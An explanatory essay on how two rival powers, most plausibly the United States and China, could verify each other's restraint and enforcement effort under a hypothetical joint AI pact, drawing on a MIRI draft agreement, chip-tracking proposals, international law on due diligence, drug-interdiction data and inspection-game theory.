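# Verifying that a partner enforces an AI agreement against others, not only that it keeps to the agreement itself

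## What would each partner promise to do, and have to prove?

A joint enforcement pact on artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement between two rival powers, most plausibly the United States and China, to limit their own dangerous AI development and to police everyone else's together. No such pact exists. The reason to include policing is that other developers could catch up while the partners held back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but left the rest of the world alone, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group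 that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Each partner in a pact would have to verify that the other keeps to the limits and also enforces them against others.

Suppose a firm in a third country wants to train a model that the pact forbids. It buys 1,600 AI chips in the United States through a trading company, in small lots, with paperwork that names a university as the user. The chips pass through a Chinese port, described as ordinary office servers, and reach a warehouse in the firm's home country. The firm also rents computing from a Chinese cloud company, under a shell company's name, for its preparatory experiments. The American and Chinese governments have both promised to prevent such purchases, shipments and rentals, and each has had a chance to do so in this case.

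AI chips are processors built for the vast number of multiplications that AI models need. A developer trains a model by running many of these chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. A cloud is one or more data centres whose owner rents out computing over a network, so customers do not need to own chips.

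The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. The ban is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Groups of up to 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would not be monitored because they are too slow. On Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the ban. The invented firm has 1,600 chips, which would cost about $50 million at the same price. If they worked together as efficiently, they would reach the ban in about a week.

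### Restraint and enforcement effort

Restraint means that a state keeps its own AI development, and that of projects it runs or hosts, within the agreed limits. Enforcement effort means the resources and will that a state puts into finding, stopping and punishing violations by third parties. Third parties are states, companies or groups, other than the two partners, whose AI activity the pact restricts.

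To prove its own restraint, a partner has to show where its chips are and what kind of work they do. Inspections, power readings and workload checks can all provide evidence of this. Proving enforcement effort means showing that its officials tried hard to make others comply, even if they failed.

The cloud company's case could fall under either promise. Part of the forbidden project is running on Chinese soil, so one could accuse China of breaking its promise of restraint. The more sensible reading is that China has an enforcement problem if its government knows nothing of the customer, but is hosting the project, and so breaking restraint, once it knows and lets the work continue. A pact would have to spell out this distinction. Even then, applying it would depend on what officials knew and when, which outsiders seldom get to see.

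### What complete enforcement would look like

Someone has to detect the scheme first. Full enforcement would require American licensing officials to notice that the university never took delivery, Chinese customs officers to open the container of "office servers", a cloud company to know who is behind its customers, and intelligence services to look for the warehouse. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They say it is unclear whether the services could find one of 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A site with 1,600 chips is near the size where detection is unclear, so an honest and well-funded search could miss it.

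Once a suspected violation is found, officials have to trace serial numbers and payments back to the people who gave the orders, and share what they find. A partner doing its full share would send case referrals (files of evidence on suspected violators for the other partner to act on) and respond promptly to those it receives. Interdiction, the stopping and seizing of goods in transit, would have to catch the other shipments on the same route, not just the one exposed by a tip-off.

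In China, shutting the project down means closing every account the firm controls, under whatever name, and keeping the records. Neither partner has police powers in the firm's home country, but they can press its government to act and back the request with trade restrictions, asset freezes or visa bans. Fully keeping the promise there would mean using that pressure, not just asking once.

Prosecutors would then have to pursue the organisers, and the penalties would have to outweigh the profit. Finally, the government would have to prevent a restart, since seizing 1,600 chips would be wasted work if it then auctioned them off. Under a useful rule in the MIRI draft, broken or surplus chips count as working chips until an international body certifies their destruction, and nobody may resell the parts without that body's permission.

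### Promising a result or promising to try

International lawyers distinguish two kinds of obligation that a state can take on. A state breaks an obligation of result whenever the agreed outcome fails to come about, but it breaks an obligation of conduct only if it doesn't try hard enough. Lawyers usually call the required level of effort "due diligence".

The best-known ruling on this point came in Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia, which largely concerned Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces massacred the men of the Muslim community in July 1995. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records that the judges did not hold Serbia responsible for committing the genocide, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed or controlled the killers. They did find that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent it. That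 duty is "one of conduct and not one of result", so a state must use all the means reasonably available to it and is responsible only if it manifestly fails to do so. The court found a breach because Serbia had close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serbs, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and could not show that it had taken any step to prevent the massacre. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia definitely had the power to stop it.

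Parts of this ruling should worry anyone drafting an AI agreement. A state can breach the duty to prevent genocide only if a genocide happens. By analogy, a partner that never looked for smugglers would not be in breach until a third party built the forbidden cluster. The court also gave Bosnia only a declaration, not financial compensation, because it could not conclude with enough certainty that a proper effort would have averted the killing. Judge Skotnikov, who voted against the finding on prevention, thought the court's version of the duty "hardly measurable at all in legal terms". He would have limited it to territory that a state controls, and made it a duty of result there.

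The judges were less divided on the duty to punish (fourteen to one) than on the duty to prevent (twelve to three). Serbia had failed to find and hand over General Ratko Mladić, whom an international tribunal had indicted for genocide, despite plentiful reports that he had been in the country. A court can check whether a state has handed over a named fugitive in a known place. Case referrals will therefore probably be easier to check than how hard a customs service searches.

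Illegal fishing is a closer parallel to chip smuggling, because the offenders are private and want money. A group of West African states asked what a flag state, the country whose flag a ship flies, owes them when its ships fish illegally in their waters. The answer was again due diligence, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Tribunal Delivers Its Advisory Opinion Regarding Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Activities* (2015). A flag state is liable for an illegal catch only if it failed to take all the necessary measures, including enforcement. Chatham House, a London policy institute, quotes the opinion's description of the standard: "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". The tribunal added that a flag state that receives a report of illegal fishing must investigate, act if appropriate, and tell the reporting state what it did, a duty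 that is much easier to check.

A promise to enforce will nearly always be a promise of effort. A government can guarantee its own restraint, because it controls the projects in question, but it cannot guarantee that smugglers will fail. Some forbidden chips or computing will reach third parties despite enforcement (leakage). If every leak were a breach, an honest partner would soon be in violation and would have a good reason not to look for leaks. Compliance therefore has to be judged by effort, and the offence to worry about is shirking, which means deliberately enforcing less than promised.

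Drafters can still turn parts of the duty to enforce into duties of result, such as passing the law by a set date, answering a referral within five days, or admitting inspectors within 24 hours. The other partner can easily check whether these deadlines were met, but a government can meet them all while doing very little else to enforce the agreement.

### The MIRI draft

The MIRI agreement, published in November 2025, is a good test case because its fifteen articles spell out who decides what. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, coordinate the monitoring of data centres and receive declarations, and either council member could veto the body's decisions. Other states could join as parties, and the export controls are aimed at those that stay out.

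Under Article VI, chip sales among parties carry a presumption of approval, while sales of chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties carry a presumption of denial. If the invented firm's home country had stayed out, the firm would have had little hope of buying its 1,600 chips lawfully, but it could still have rented chips through the cloud. The draft lets non-parties use chips in party states this way, on the grounds that the technical body monitors those chips anyway. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals only as a further option. If export controls fail, Article XII allows parties to go beyond sanctions to cyber sabotage, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. The acting state must publish its reasons, which the council reviews.

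The wording on restraint is firm. Each party "ensures" that every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its jurisdiction is in a declared facility, and it updates its register of these clusters at least every 90 days. The wording on policing others is weaker, and weakest for non-parties. At home, parties make "reasonable efforts" to notice chip sales that might add up to a new cluster, which is a due diligence standard. Article I commits each party either to assist other parties' reasonable measures towards non-parties or simply not to impede them, so a party can comply by doing nothing. Article X encourages parties, but expressly does not oblige them, to help detect dangerous work in non-party countries. Article XII allows parties to act but does not require them to.

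That leaves little promised effort against outsiders to verify. The draft's stated reason is that superintelligence would threaten every state, so all parties already have strong incentives to watch anyone capable of building it, and a duty to do so seems unnecessary. This looks like the draft's weakest assumption, because a shared danger gives each partner a reason to want the policing done but also a reason to let the other pay for it and quarrel with friendly governments over it.

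The draft's provisions for checking enforcement mostly concern a party's own territory. Foreign monitors may accompany local authorities as they round up chips and move them to declared sites, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might deliberately undermine its own round-up. Article IX requires penalties heavy enough to deter banned research. The verification methods it lists, such as interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations, would show whether the research continues but not whether anyone had been penalised for it.

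A party that suspects another of slack implementation can complain. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaint then goes to the Executive Council, which needs consensus to find a violation or approve a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site). The text makes no exception when the accused is a council member. If the United States thought that China was being lenient with the cloud company, it would need China's vote for a finding of violation, and vice versa. Each power would then rely on its own intelligence services, though the draft helps them by requiring the technical body to give both powers everything it collects, unfiltered.

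### Where diplomacy stands

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and the talks of autumn 2026 have far smaller aims. President Xi Jinping and President Donald Trump agreed in Washington in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe it as a line for AI incidents and add a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House speaks of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses that name for AI in general, while MIRI uses the word more narrowly. The American proposal for an AI incident alert system had left chip export controls aside, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.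 The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes a plan of action for US-China relations in general.

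None of these steps commits either government to stop a third party's project. The two are still opponents on chips, the thing a joint pact would most need to control. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls outlasted the Shenzhen meeting. The analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count new American curbs on AI chips among the things most likely to strain the détente.

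## How well can each partner verify the other's own restraint?

Researchers have studied how rivals could check each other's restraint far more closely than how they could check each other's policing, so restraint is the natural point of comparison. Under the basic plan, each government declares the large groups of AI chips on its territory and what their owners use them for, and the other government tests the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the test into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it stayed within the rules, whether the declared chips are also doing something undeclared, and whether the country has other chips that it never declared.

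A partner that cheats needs to evade only one of these checks, and it will choose the one least likely to catch it. Baker and colleagues therefore consider a verification system about as strong as its weakest check, which will often be the search for undeclared chips.

### Counting the chips

The first step is a register of AI chips. The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days to list every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with its location, the type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. After that, nobody may move AI chips without giving 14 days' notice and getting approval. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think regulators could set up a chip register in less than a year.

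A chip register contains only what the owner reports, so verifiers would compare it with the supply chain. Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, and inspectors could follow new chips from those factories to the data centre. For chips already sold, foreign inspectors could spot-check the sales records of manufacturers and server companies.

Older chips are the problem, because millions were in use before anyone tracked them centrally, and some left the official record long ago. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. We can't infer from this figure how China would behave in a pact, since China is the destination of that trade and not a partner in stopping it. But the first register could miss a very large number of chips.

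### Visiting sites and finding hidden ones

At declared data centres, inspectors would count a random sample of chips and leave cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed between visits. This is routine in the nuclear field, where the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals. For suspected sites, the MIRI draft adds challenge inspections. Once the Executive Council approves one, the host government has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may meanwhile search anyone who leaves. A country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

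Somebody has to suspect a site first, and the likelihood of that depends mostly on the site's size. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements of difficulty with their figures for how quickly each cluster could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the ban | How hard to find | What would help a foreign verifier most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy | Satellite images, power data, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
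| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | The same, plus watching the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Sales records, black-market monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers; satellites help a little |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size | As for 1,000, but without satellites |

Large data centres are hard to hide mainly because they use so much electricity. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. It needs large transmission lines, which show up even on public satellite images, and it gives off a great deal of heat. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible by satellite. Verifiers could also visit every site with unusually high power consumption, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre.

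None of this works well for small sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so a covert cluster could be hidden inside an ordinary one. Chips' work per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a cluster with the same computing capacity will draw less power and be even harder to detect.

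A state could also hide a big project by splitting it across smaller sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could do the work of one site with 100,000, and Scher and Thiergart think that a government set on cheating would willingly pay 30% more for the concealment. They therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also assumes that splitting will cost little, and concludes that verification has to reach small data centres as well as large ones.

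### Checking what the chips are doing

Once the verifiers know where the chips are, they need to tell forbidden training from permitted work, most of which will be inference (running finished models). The least intrusive method is workload classification, which infers the type of work from outside measurements such as power draw. Training usually uses more of a chip's capacity than inference does, 40% compared with 20% in Scher and Thiergart's illustration. A cheat could slow its training to 20% so that it looked like inference. The run would then need twice as much time or twice as many chips, which a determined state could accept.

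Inspectors could make workload classification harder to fool by first measuring workloads whose code they had checked themselves. Scher and Thiergart think this method could be ready in under two years, but it would require showing foreign inspectors very sensitive code. Baker and colleagues count classification only as a supplement, because it can't tell one kind of training from another.

Compute accounting is stricter. The operator declares every job, the verifiers confirm a sample by rerunning parts of it on computers that both sides trust, and everyone adds up the hours. If the confirmed jobs used nearly all the time the chips had available, too little time was left for a secret one.

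How much chip use a partner would have to hide depends on the agreement's limit. On Scher and colleagues' figures, a run reaches the MIRI ban after about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a 4% error in the accounts could hide a forbidden run. With 100,000 chips, a 0.4% error would be enough. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for much bigger violations, involving thousands of chips over several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months use 2.9 million chip-hours, ten times the MIRI limit. Baker and colleagues expect outside sensors to leave significant margins of error, so a pact with limits as low as MIRI's would need something more precise or more intrusive.

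A cruder option is to limit the speed of connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a small group of chips and only slow ones to the outside, which would make a large training run impractical without anyone having to read the code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

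### Relying on insiders

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built and maintained the data centres. Verifiers could interview staff, meet them regularly in person so that their employer could not silence them, and pay for good information. Intelligence agencies would also keep recruiting sources.

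Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of any size above the 16-chip limit. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, because a state could confine a secret project to a few loyal, closely watched people, and AI will reduce the number of people such a project needs. Their caution seems right when the state itself is the suspect. The MIRI draft bans retaliation and promises informants asylum abroad, but a citizen who reports a secret government project would have to leave the country to receive that asylum.

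### What is ready now

The methods that rely on people are available today. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, published in March 2026, says that inspections could begin almost immediately once there is political agreement to let inspectors in. Most of the technical methods are still years away. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure monitoring processors to existing chips would take one to three years, and that replacing the chips with better-protected ones would take two to five. Nobody has yet built the jointly trusted data centre that would re-run samples of secret work.

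Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. Experts consulted for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) disagreed widely about whether verification could be built into the hardware. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

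Little had changed by late 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint US–Chinese paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, still describes mechanisms that "vary in maturity" and need further research and testing. AI companies would like work on verification to go faster. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) reports that in July leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing frontier AI.

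Harack and colleagues' "not today" refers to checking what running chips are computing without exposing secrets. It is much easier to check that chips are switched off, which the MIRI draft requires wherever the technical body can't be sure what they are doing. Two governments that were worried enough could verify a shutdown of known chips now, but they would lose the use of those chips until the better methods arrived.

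### How clean inspections add up

No single inspection would settle whether a rival is hiding something, but repeated inspections can come close. Suppose a country has a covert cluster and each round of inspections has a 30% chance of finding it, independent of earlier rounds. The 30% is invented, since nobody has measured the real figure. The chance that ten rounds all miss the cluster is then 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

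Suppose the other government initially put the probability of a covert cluster at 50%. If inspectors never raise false alarms, an honest country always passes all ten rounds, while a cheating one does so 2.8% of the time. After ten clean rounds, the probability of a covert cluster therefore falls to 0.028 ÷ (1 + 0.028), or about 2.7%.

Evidence builds up like this only if inspectors have a limited set of places to look, which is why they need the chip counts. If 3,000 chips are missing from the register, inspectors know roughly how much they are looking for and who last had the chips. If the number of missing chips is unknown and any warehouse might hold them, finding nothing at one warehouse means very little.

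Inspectors also have to be able to recognise a violation. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster above the limit is a violation whatever its purpose, so nobody has to prove intent. Inspectors need a right of access as well. Baker and colleagues point out that refusing access can itself count as a sign of guilt, as it does in nuclear inspections. The MIRI draft is weak here because the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection on its own soil.

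The arithmetic also depends on the rounds being independent, and in practice they often won't be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the cluster is somewhere the inspectors will never go, such as a naval base, and that they have a 37.5% chance per round of finding it anywhere else. The overall chance of finding it in the first round is still 30%. But ten clean rounds now leave a 17% probability that the cluster exists, rather than 2.7%, and another hundred would barely lower it. In the extreme case, where a cluster missed in the first round is missed in every later one, ten clean rounds provide no more evidence than one, and the probability falls only to 41%.

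The remedy is to use a different method of detection. If an intelligence source had an even chance of hearing about the cluster wherever it was, and heard nothing, the 17% probability would drop to about 9%. This is why Baker and colleagues favour combining several largely independent methods.

Time is the other difficulty, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 12 days, while ten challenge inspections would use up half a year's quota. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous, so one missed run should not be a disaster, but that margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year, so a model that took 10,000 chips in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

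### When the violator is one of the state's own companies

Under the MIRI draft, a party may not exceed the training limits itself or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. The United States and China would each have to police their domestic AI companies. Verifying a partner's restraint therefore partly means checking that it enforces the limits at home.

Foreign verifiers depend most on the state they are checking when chips have to be found and rounded up. For clusters of around 100 chips or fewer, Scher and colleagues rate sting operations, in which police pose as chip dealers, as very useful to domestic authorities but of no use to foreign verifiers, who could hardly run them in another country. If a government deliberately undermines its own round-up of chips, the MIRI draft relies on intelligence and challenge inspections.

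Suppose that inspectors find 300 undeclared chips at a private firm in Texas. American officials may have missed them, ignored them or protected the owner. Baker and colleagues suggest judging by who reports violations. A government should notice violations on its own territory before foreigners do, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. It could equally indicate an understaffed agency. But the other partner can establish that the limit was broken without knowing the reason, because the United States agreed to let inspectors in and they can count the chips.

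## Why is enforcement effort harder to verify than restraint?

Now suppose the 300 undeclared chips turn up in a warehouse in a third country instead of in Texas, after leaving the United States through an American port. Counting them proves that smugglers succeeded, but the United States has broken a promise of effort only if its officials didn't try to stop the smuggling, which the count doesn't prove.

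### What would have happened otherwise

Judging a partner's effort requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the partner had tried harder. Suppose that, in the same year, a diligent customs service stops 60% of smuggled chip shipments and a shirking one stops 15%. The diligent service deters most smugglers, and the rest attempt only five shipments, of which it seizes three. The shirking service deters fewer, so smugglers attempt 20 shipments, of which it also seizes three. A foreign government that sees only the seizure figures can't tell the two services apart.

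An observer could tell the diligent service from the shirking one if it knew the leakage, meaning how many shipments got through, which is two for the diligent service and 17 for the shirking one. But leakage also depends on how badly people want chips. If prices soared and smugglers attempted 40 shipments against the diligent service, it would seize 24 and let 16 through, nearly as many as the shirking service. The observer would need to know both seizures and leakage to see that one service stopped 24 out of 40 shipments and the other three out of 20.

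The United States has struggled to verify enforcement by its own drug agencies. *Drug Interdiction* (1990), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reported that the government was spending about $2 billion a year on stopping drug shipments and had no good way to measure the results. Between 1987 and 1989, the Coast Guard's marijuana seizures fell by about 76%, while the Border Patrol's more than doubled. The Coast Guard might have become less effective, or it might have driven smugglers to use land routes. Officials believed that air patrols had similarly led smugglers to stop flying drugs into Florida and instead fly them to northern Mexico and drive them across the border. Nobody knew the total amount crossing the border, so nobody could work out what share the agencies were catching.

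Even the share of smuggled goods intercepted can be a misleading measure of enforcement effort. Smugglers under pressure may accept more losses or pay for safer methods, according to *Sealing the Borders*, an American study of drug interdiction. When patrols at sea made Colombian marijuana risky to smuggle, the trade seems to have moved towards Mexican and home-grown supplies. *Sealing the Borders* therefore treats both the quantity seized and the interdiction rate as flawed measures. A customs service could work as hard as it did last year but catch a smaller share because amateur smugglers had quit and only professionals remained.

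The American government eventually built a better estimate of the total. McSweeney (2020), in *Reliable drug war data*, describes a database of every known cocaine shipment through Central America, the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, intercepted or not. Officials meet every three months to review evidence from 26 American agencies and 20 foreign partners. In the 2018 fiscal year, 6% of the known shipments were intercepted.

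The Coast Guard adopted this database in 2009. The database's estimates of the cocaine flow had historically been more than 60% higher than the Coast Guard's previous ones, and auditors warned that the agency's performance could appear to have dropped. If the estimated flow rose by 60%, an agency that had reported catching 16% of it would have to report 10% for the same seizures. McSweeney suspects that this is why several agencies kept using the older, weaker estimates for years. A partner in an AI pact would face the same temptation, because looking harder for leaks would make its record appear worse.

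There is no comparable database for AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to detect chips diverted through third countries, but don't provide that ability. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. If each shipment in the customs example held 100 chips, a diligent partner and a shirking one would differ by 1,500 chips, far too few to notice in a global count with that many chips unaccounted for.

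Still, a small chance of noticing leaks is much better than none. Suppose the other partner's intelligence services had a 10% chance of noticing each shipment that got through. They would notice at least one of the shirking service's 17 leaks 83% of the time, and at least one of the diligent service's two leaks 19% of the time. If they initially thought shirking and diligence equally likely, noticing any leaks in a year would raise the probability of shirking to 81%, and noticing none would lower it to 17%. The 10% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the chances of noticing each shipment are independent. That assumption is as doubtful here as it was for rounds of inspections, because a smuggling route that the intelligence services can't see will hide every shipment that uses it.

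### Smugglers react to enforcement

A partner chooses whether to break its own limits, but the number of smuggled shipments also depends on the smugglers, who take into account what the customs service does. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) coined the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather. Police patrols, unlike rain, depend on what people do, such as how they drive.

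His argument uses an inspection game from game theory. A smuggler gains *b* if nobody checks the shipment and loses *p* if officials catch it. A check costs the enforcer *c*, and a catch is worth *v* to it, with *v* greater than *c*. For simplicity, a check always uncovers a violation. If officials checked everything, nobody would smuggle and the checks would waste money, but if they checked nothing, everybody would smuggle and checking would be worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

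The smuggler is indifferent when the expected gain equals the expected loss. If *x* is the probability of a check, then (1 − *x*)*b* = *xp*, so *x* = *b*/(*b* + *p*). The enforcer is indifferent when the expected benefit of a check equals the burden of making it. If *y* is the probability of a violation, then *c* = *yv*, so *y* = *c*/*v*. With *b* = 10, *p* = 40, *c* = 1 and *v* = 5, both probabilities are 0.2.

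Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the penalty to 80 cuts the probability of a check to 10/90, or 0.11, but leaves the probability of a violation at 0.2. The first three rows of the table give equilibrium results for 1,000 shipments that could contain smuggled chips. In the last row, the enforcer fixes its checking rate in advance.

| Situation | Checks | Violations | Caught | Got through |
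|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 200 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Penalty doubled (*p* = 80) | 111 | 200 | 22 | 178 |
| Enforcer cares less about catches (*v* = 2) | 200 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Enforcer commits in advance to checking 21% | 210 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that doubled its penalties would appear to be getting tougher, but in this model it then checks about half as often, and slightly more smuggled shipments get through. The figures are even more misleading in the third row, where a partner that has lost interest checks just as many shipments as before and makes two and a half times as many seizures, because there are so many more smugglers to catch.

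The violation rate equals *c*/*v*, the cost of a check relative to the value the partner places on a catch. A high rate could therefore mean that the partner cares little about catching violations or that checking is expensive for it, and an outsider would need to know its costs to tell which. A steady rate doesn't prove steady checking, as the second row shows. Real figures are unlikely to match these, since smugglers can only guess at the checking rate and need time to react to a change. But the model is a good reason not to treat a rise or fall in violations as a direct measure of effort.

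The result changes if the enforcer can credibly announce a checking rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who decides when to inspect by using a roulette wheel or similar device, with odds that the other side can verify. If the enforcer commits to the old equilibrium rate of 20%, a smuggler gains nothing on average, and at 21% a smuggler loses an average of 0.5 per attempt, so smuggling stops. The enforcer then has no seizures to report, and because its checks use resources with no visible return, it will be tempted to skip some. Whether the enforcer follows the draw is one of the few things the theory suggests a partner could usefully verify. Foreign observers could watch the draw and see whether officers opened the containers it picked.

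The enforcer must itself prefer compliance to catching violators. If it checks 20% of the time, each attempted violation gives it a one-in-five chance of a catch worth 5, for an average gain of 1. It will therefore want smugglers not to try only if each attempt harms it by more than 1. A customs service that depends on headlines and confiscated goods might prefer to have smugglers to catch if the leaked chips threaten someone else.

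The commitment also has to last. von Stengel models an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to use over a period and a violator who can count them. Under a credible commitment, the violator behaves until the inspections run out, then breaks the rules at every opportunity until it has done all it wanted to. A customs service that used up its inspection budget by October could still report an acceptable annual average, which wouldn't show that inspections had stopped.

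Reputation complicates verification further when interactions repeat. Özdoğan and Barlo (2021), in *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation*, model a regulator that may or may not be the type that always checks. If it faces a stream of newcomers, each of whom plays once and knows only the public record of past catches, a patient regulator can build a reputation for toughness, and eventually everyone complies. Since nobody then tests the regulator, nobody learns anything new about it, and it can stop checking without consequences. An auditor who arrived at that point would find no smuggling, even though the regulator was no longer inspecting anyone.

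A reputation for enforcement won't deter a single patient opponent for long if nobody is checking, because the opponent can try a violation every now and then and will eventually find out. The same reputation might deter one-off traders for years, but a government-backed procurement network would see through it. Andreozzi (2008), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, adds that a forward-looking police officer may tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one. Observers therefore can't assume that repeated dealings will raise or lower the number of violations, or that a partner that tolerates some smuggling is short-sighted.

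### Letting the other partner do the work

A joint pact has two enforcers, and each benefits from the other's work. Suppose a seizure is worth 10 to each partner, because it keeps chips from a project that threatens both. The partner that makes the seizure loses 14, in officers' time and in quarrels with whichever country wanted the goods. The seizure is worth making for the two together, since they gain 20 and lose 14, but the partner that makes it gains only 10 and ends up 4 worse off.

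If each partner has one such opportunity a year and both take it, each gains 6. If one shirks while the other works, the shirker gains 10 and the other loses 4. If both shirk, both get nothing. Shirking therefore leaves a partner 4 better off whatever the other does.

The partners could agree on a payment of 6 for each seizure, which would leave the partner that made the seizure with 2 and the partner that paid with 4. That would work if they wanted seizures, but they want effort, and a payment per seizure would give the shirking customs service from the earlier example exactly as much as the diligent one.

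Economists call this a hidden-action problem. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) writes the simplest version as *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *x* is the result, *e* is the agent's effort and *ε* is outside luck. Others can see only the result. They should judge it by how much more likely it would be with high effort than with low effort. Three seizures are equally likely from both customs services, so they are no evidence of effort. A better result can even be evidence of less effort, if it suggests that conditions were good and the agent should have done better still. This could be true of a hundred seizures by a partner surrounded by smugglers.

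Holmström's "informativeness principle" is a useful test for any proposed indicator. It holds that a new signal has value only if it adds information about what the agent did, beyond what is already known. His example is burglary insurance. A break-in is evidence about whether the owner took precautions, but if precautions don't affect how much a burglar takes, the size of the loss adds nothing. Similarly, knowing whether a smuggled consignment passed through a scanner the partner had promised to run would help in judging the partner's effort. The number of chips in the box would matter a great deal for the pact but would add little information about that effort.

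The same principle explains why it helps to compare agents who face the same luck. If seizures fall at every port in a region in the same month, the smugglers have probably changed their methods, whereas a fall at only one port suggests that its customs officers are making less effort. The United States and China have different borders, trade and smugglers, so comparing the two countries would do little to separate effort from luck. Comparing ports within each country might work better. Holmström warns, though, that agents competing for a good score may stop cooperating, or may collude.

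He also warns that when a job has several tasks, strong rewards for the ones that are easy to measure draw effort away from the others. He thinks this probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because the company pushed for measurable success in exploration while safety was harder to monitor. In a joint pact, it is easier to measure whether a partner replies to case referrals within five days than whether it searches patiently for shipments nobody has reported. A partner under pressure to meet the deadline may well take officers off the search, which is a real drawback of the otherwise sensible idea of writing measurable duties into the agreement.

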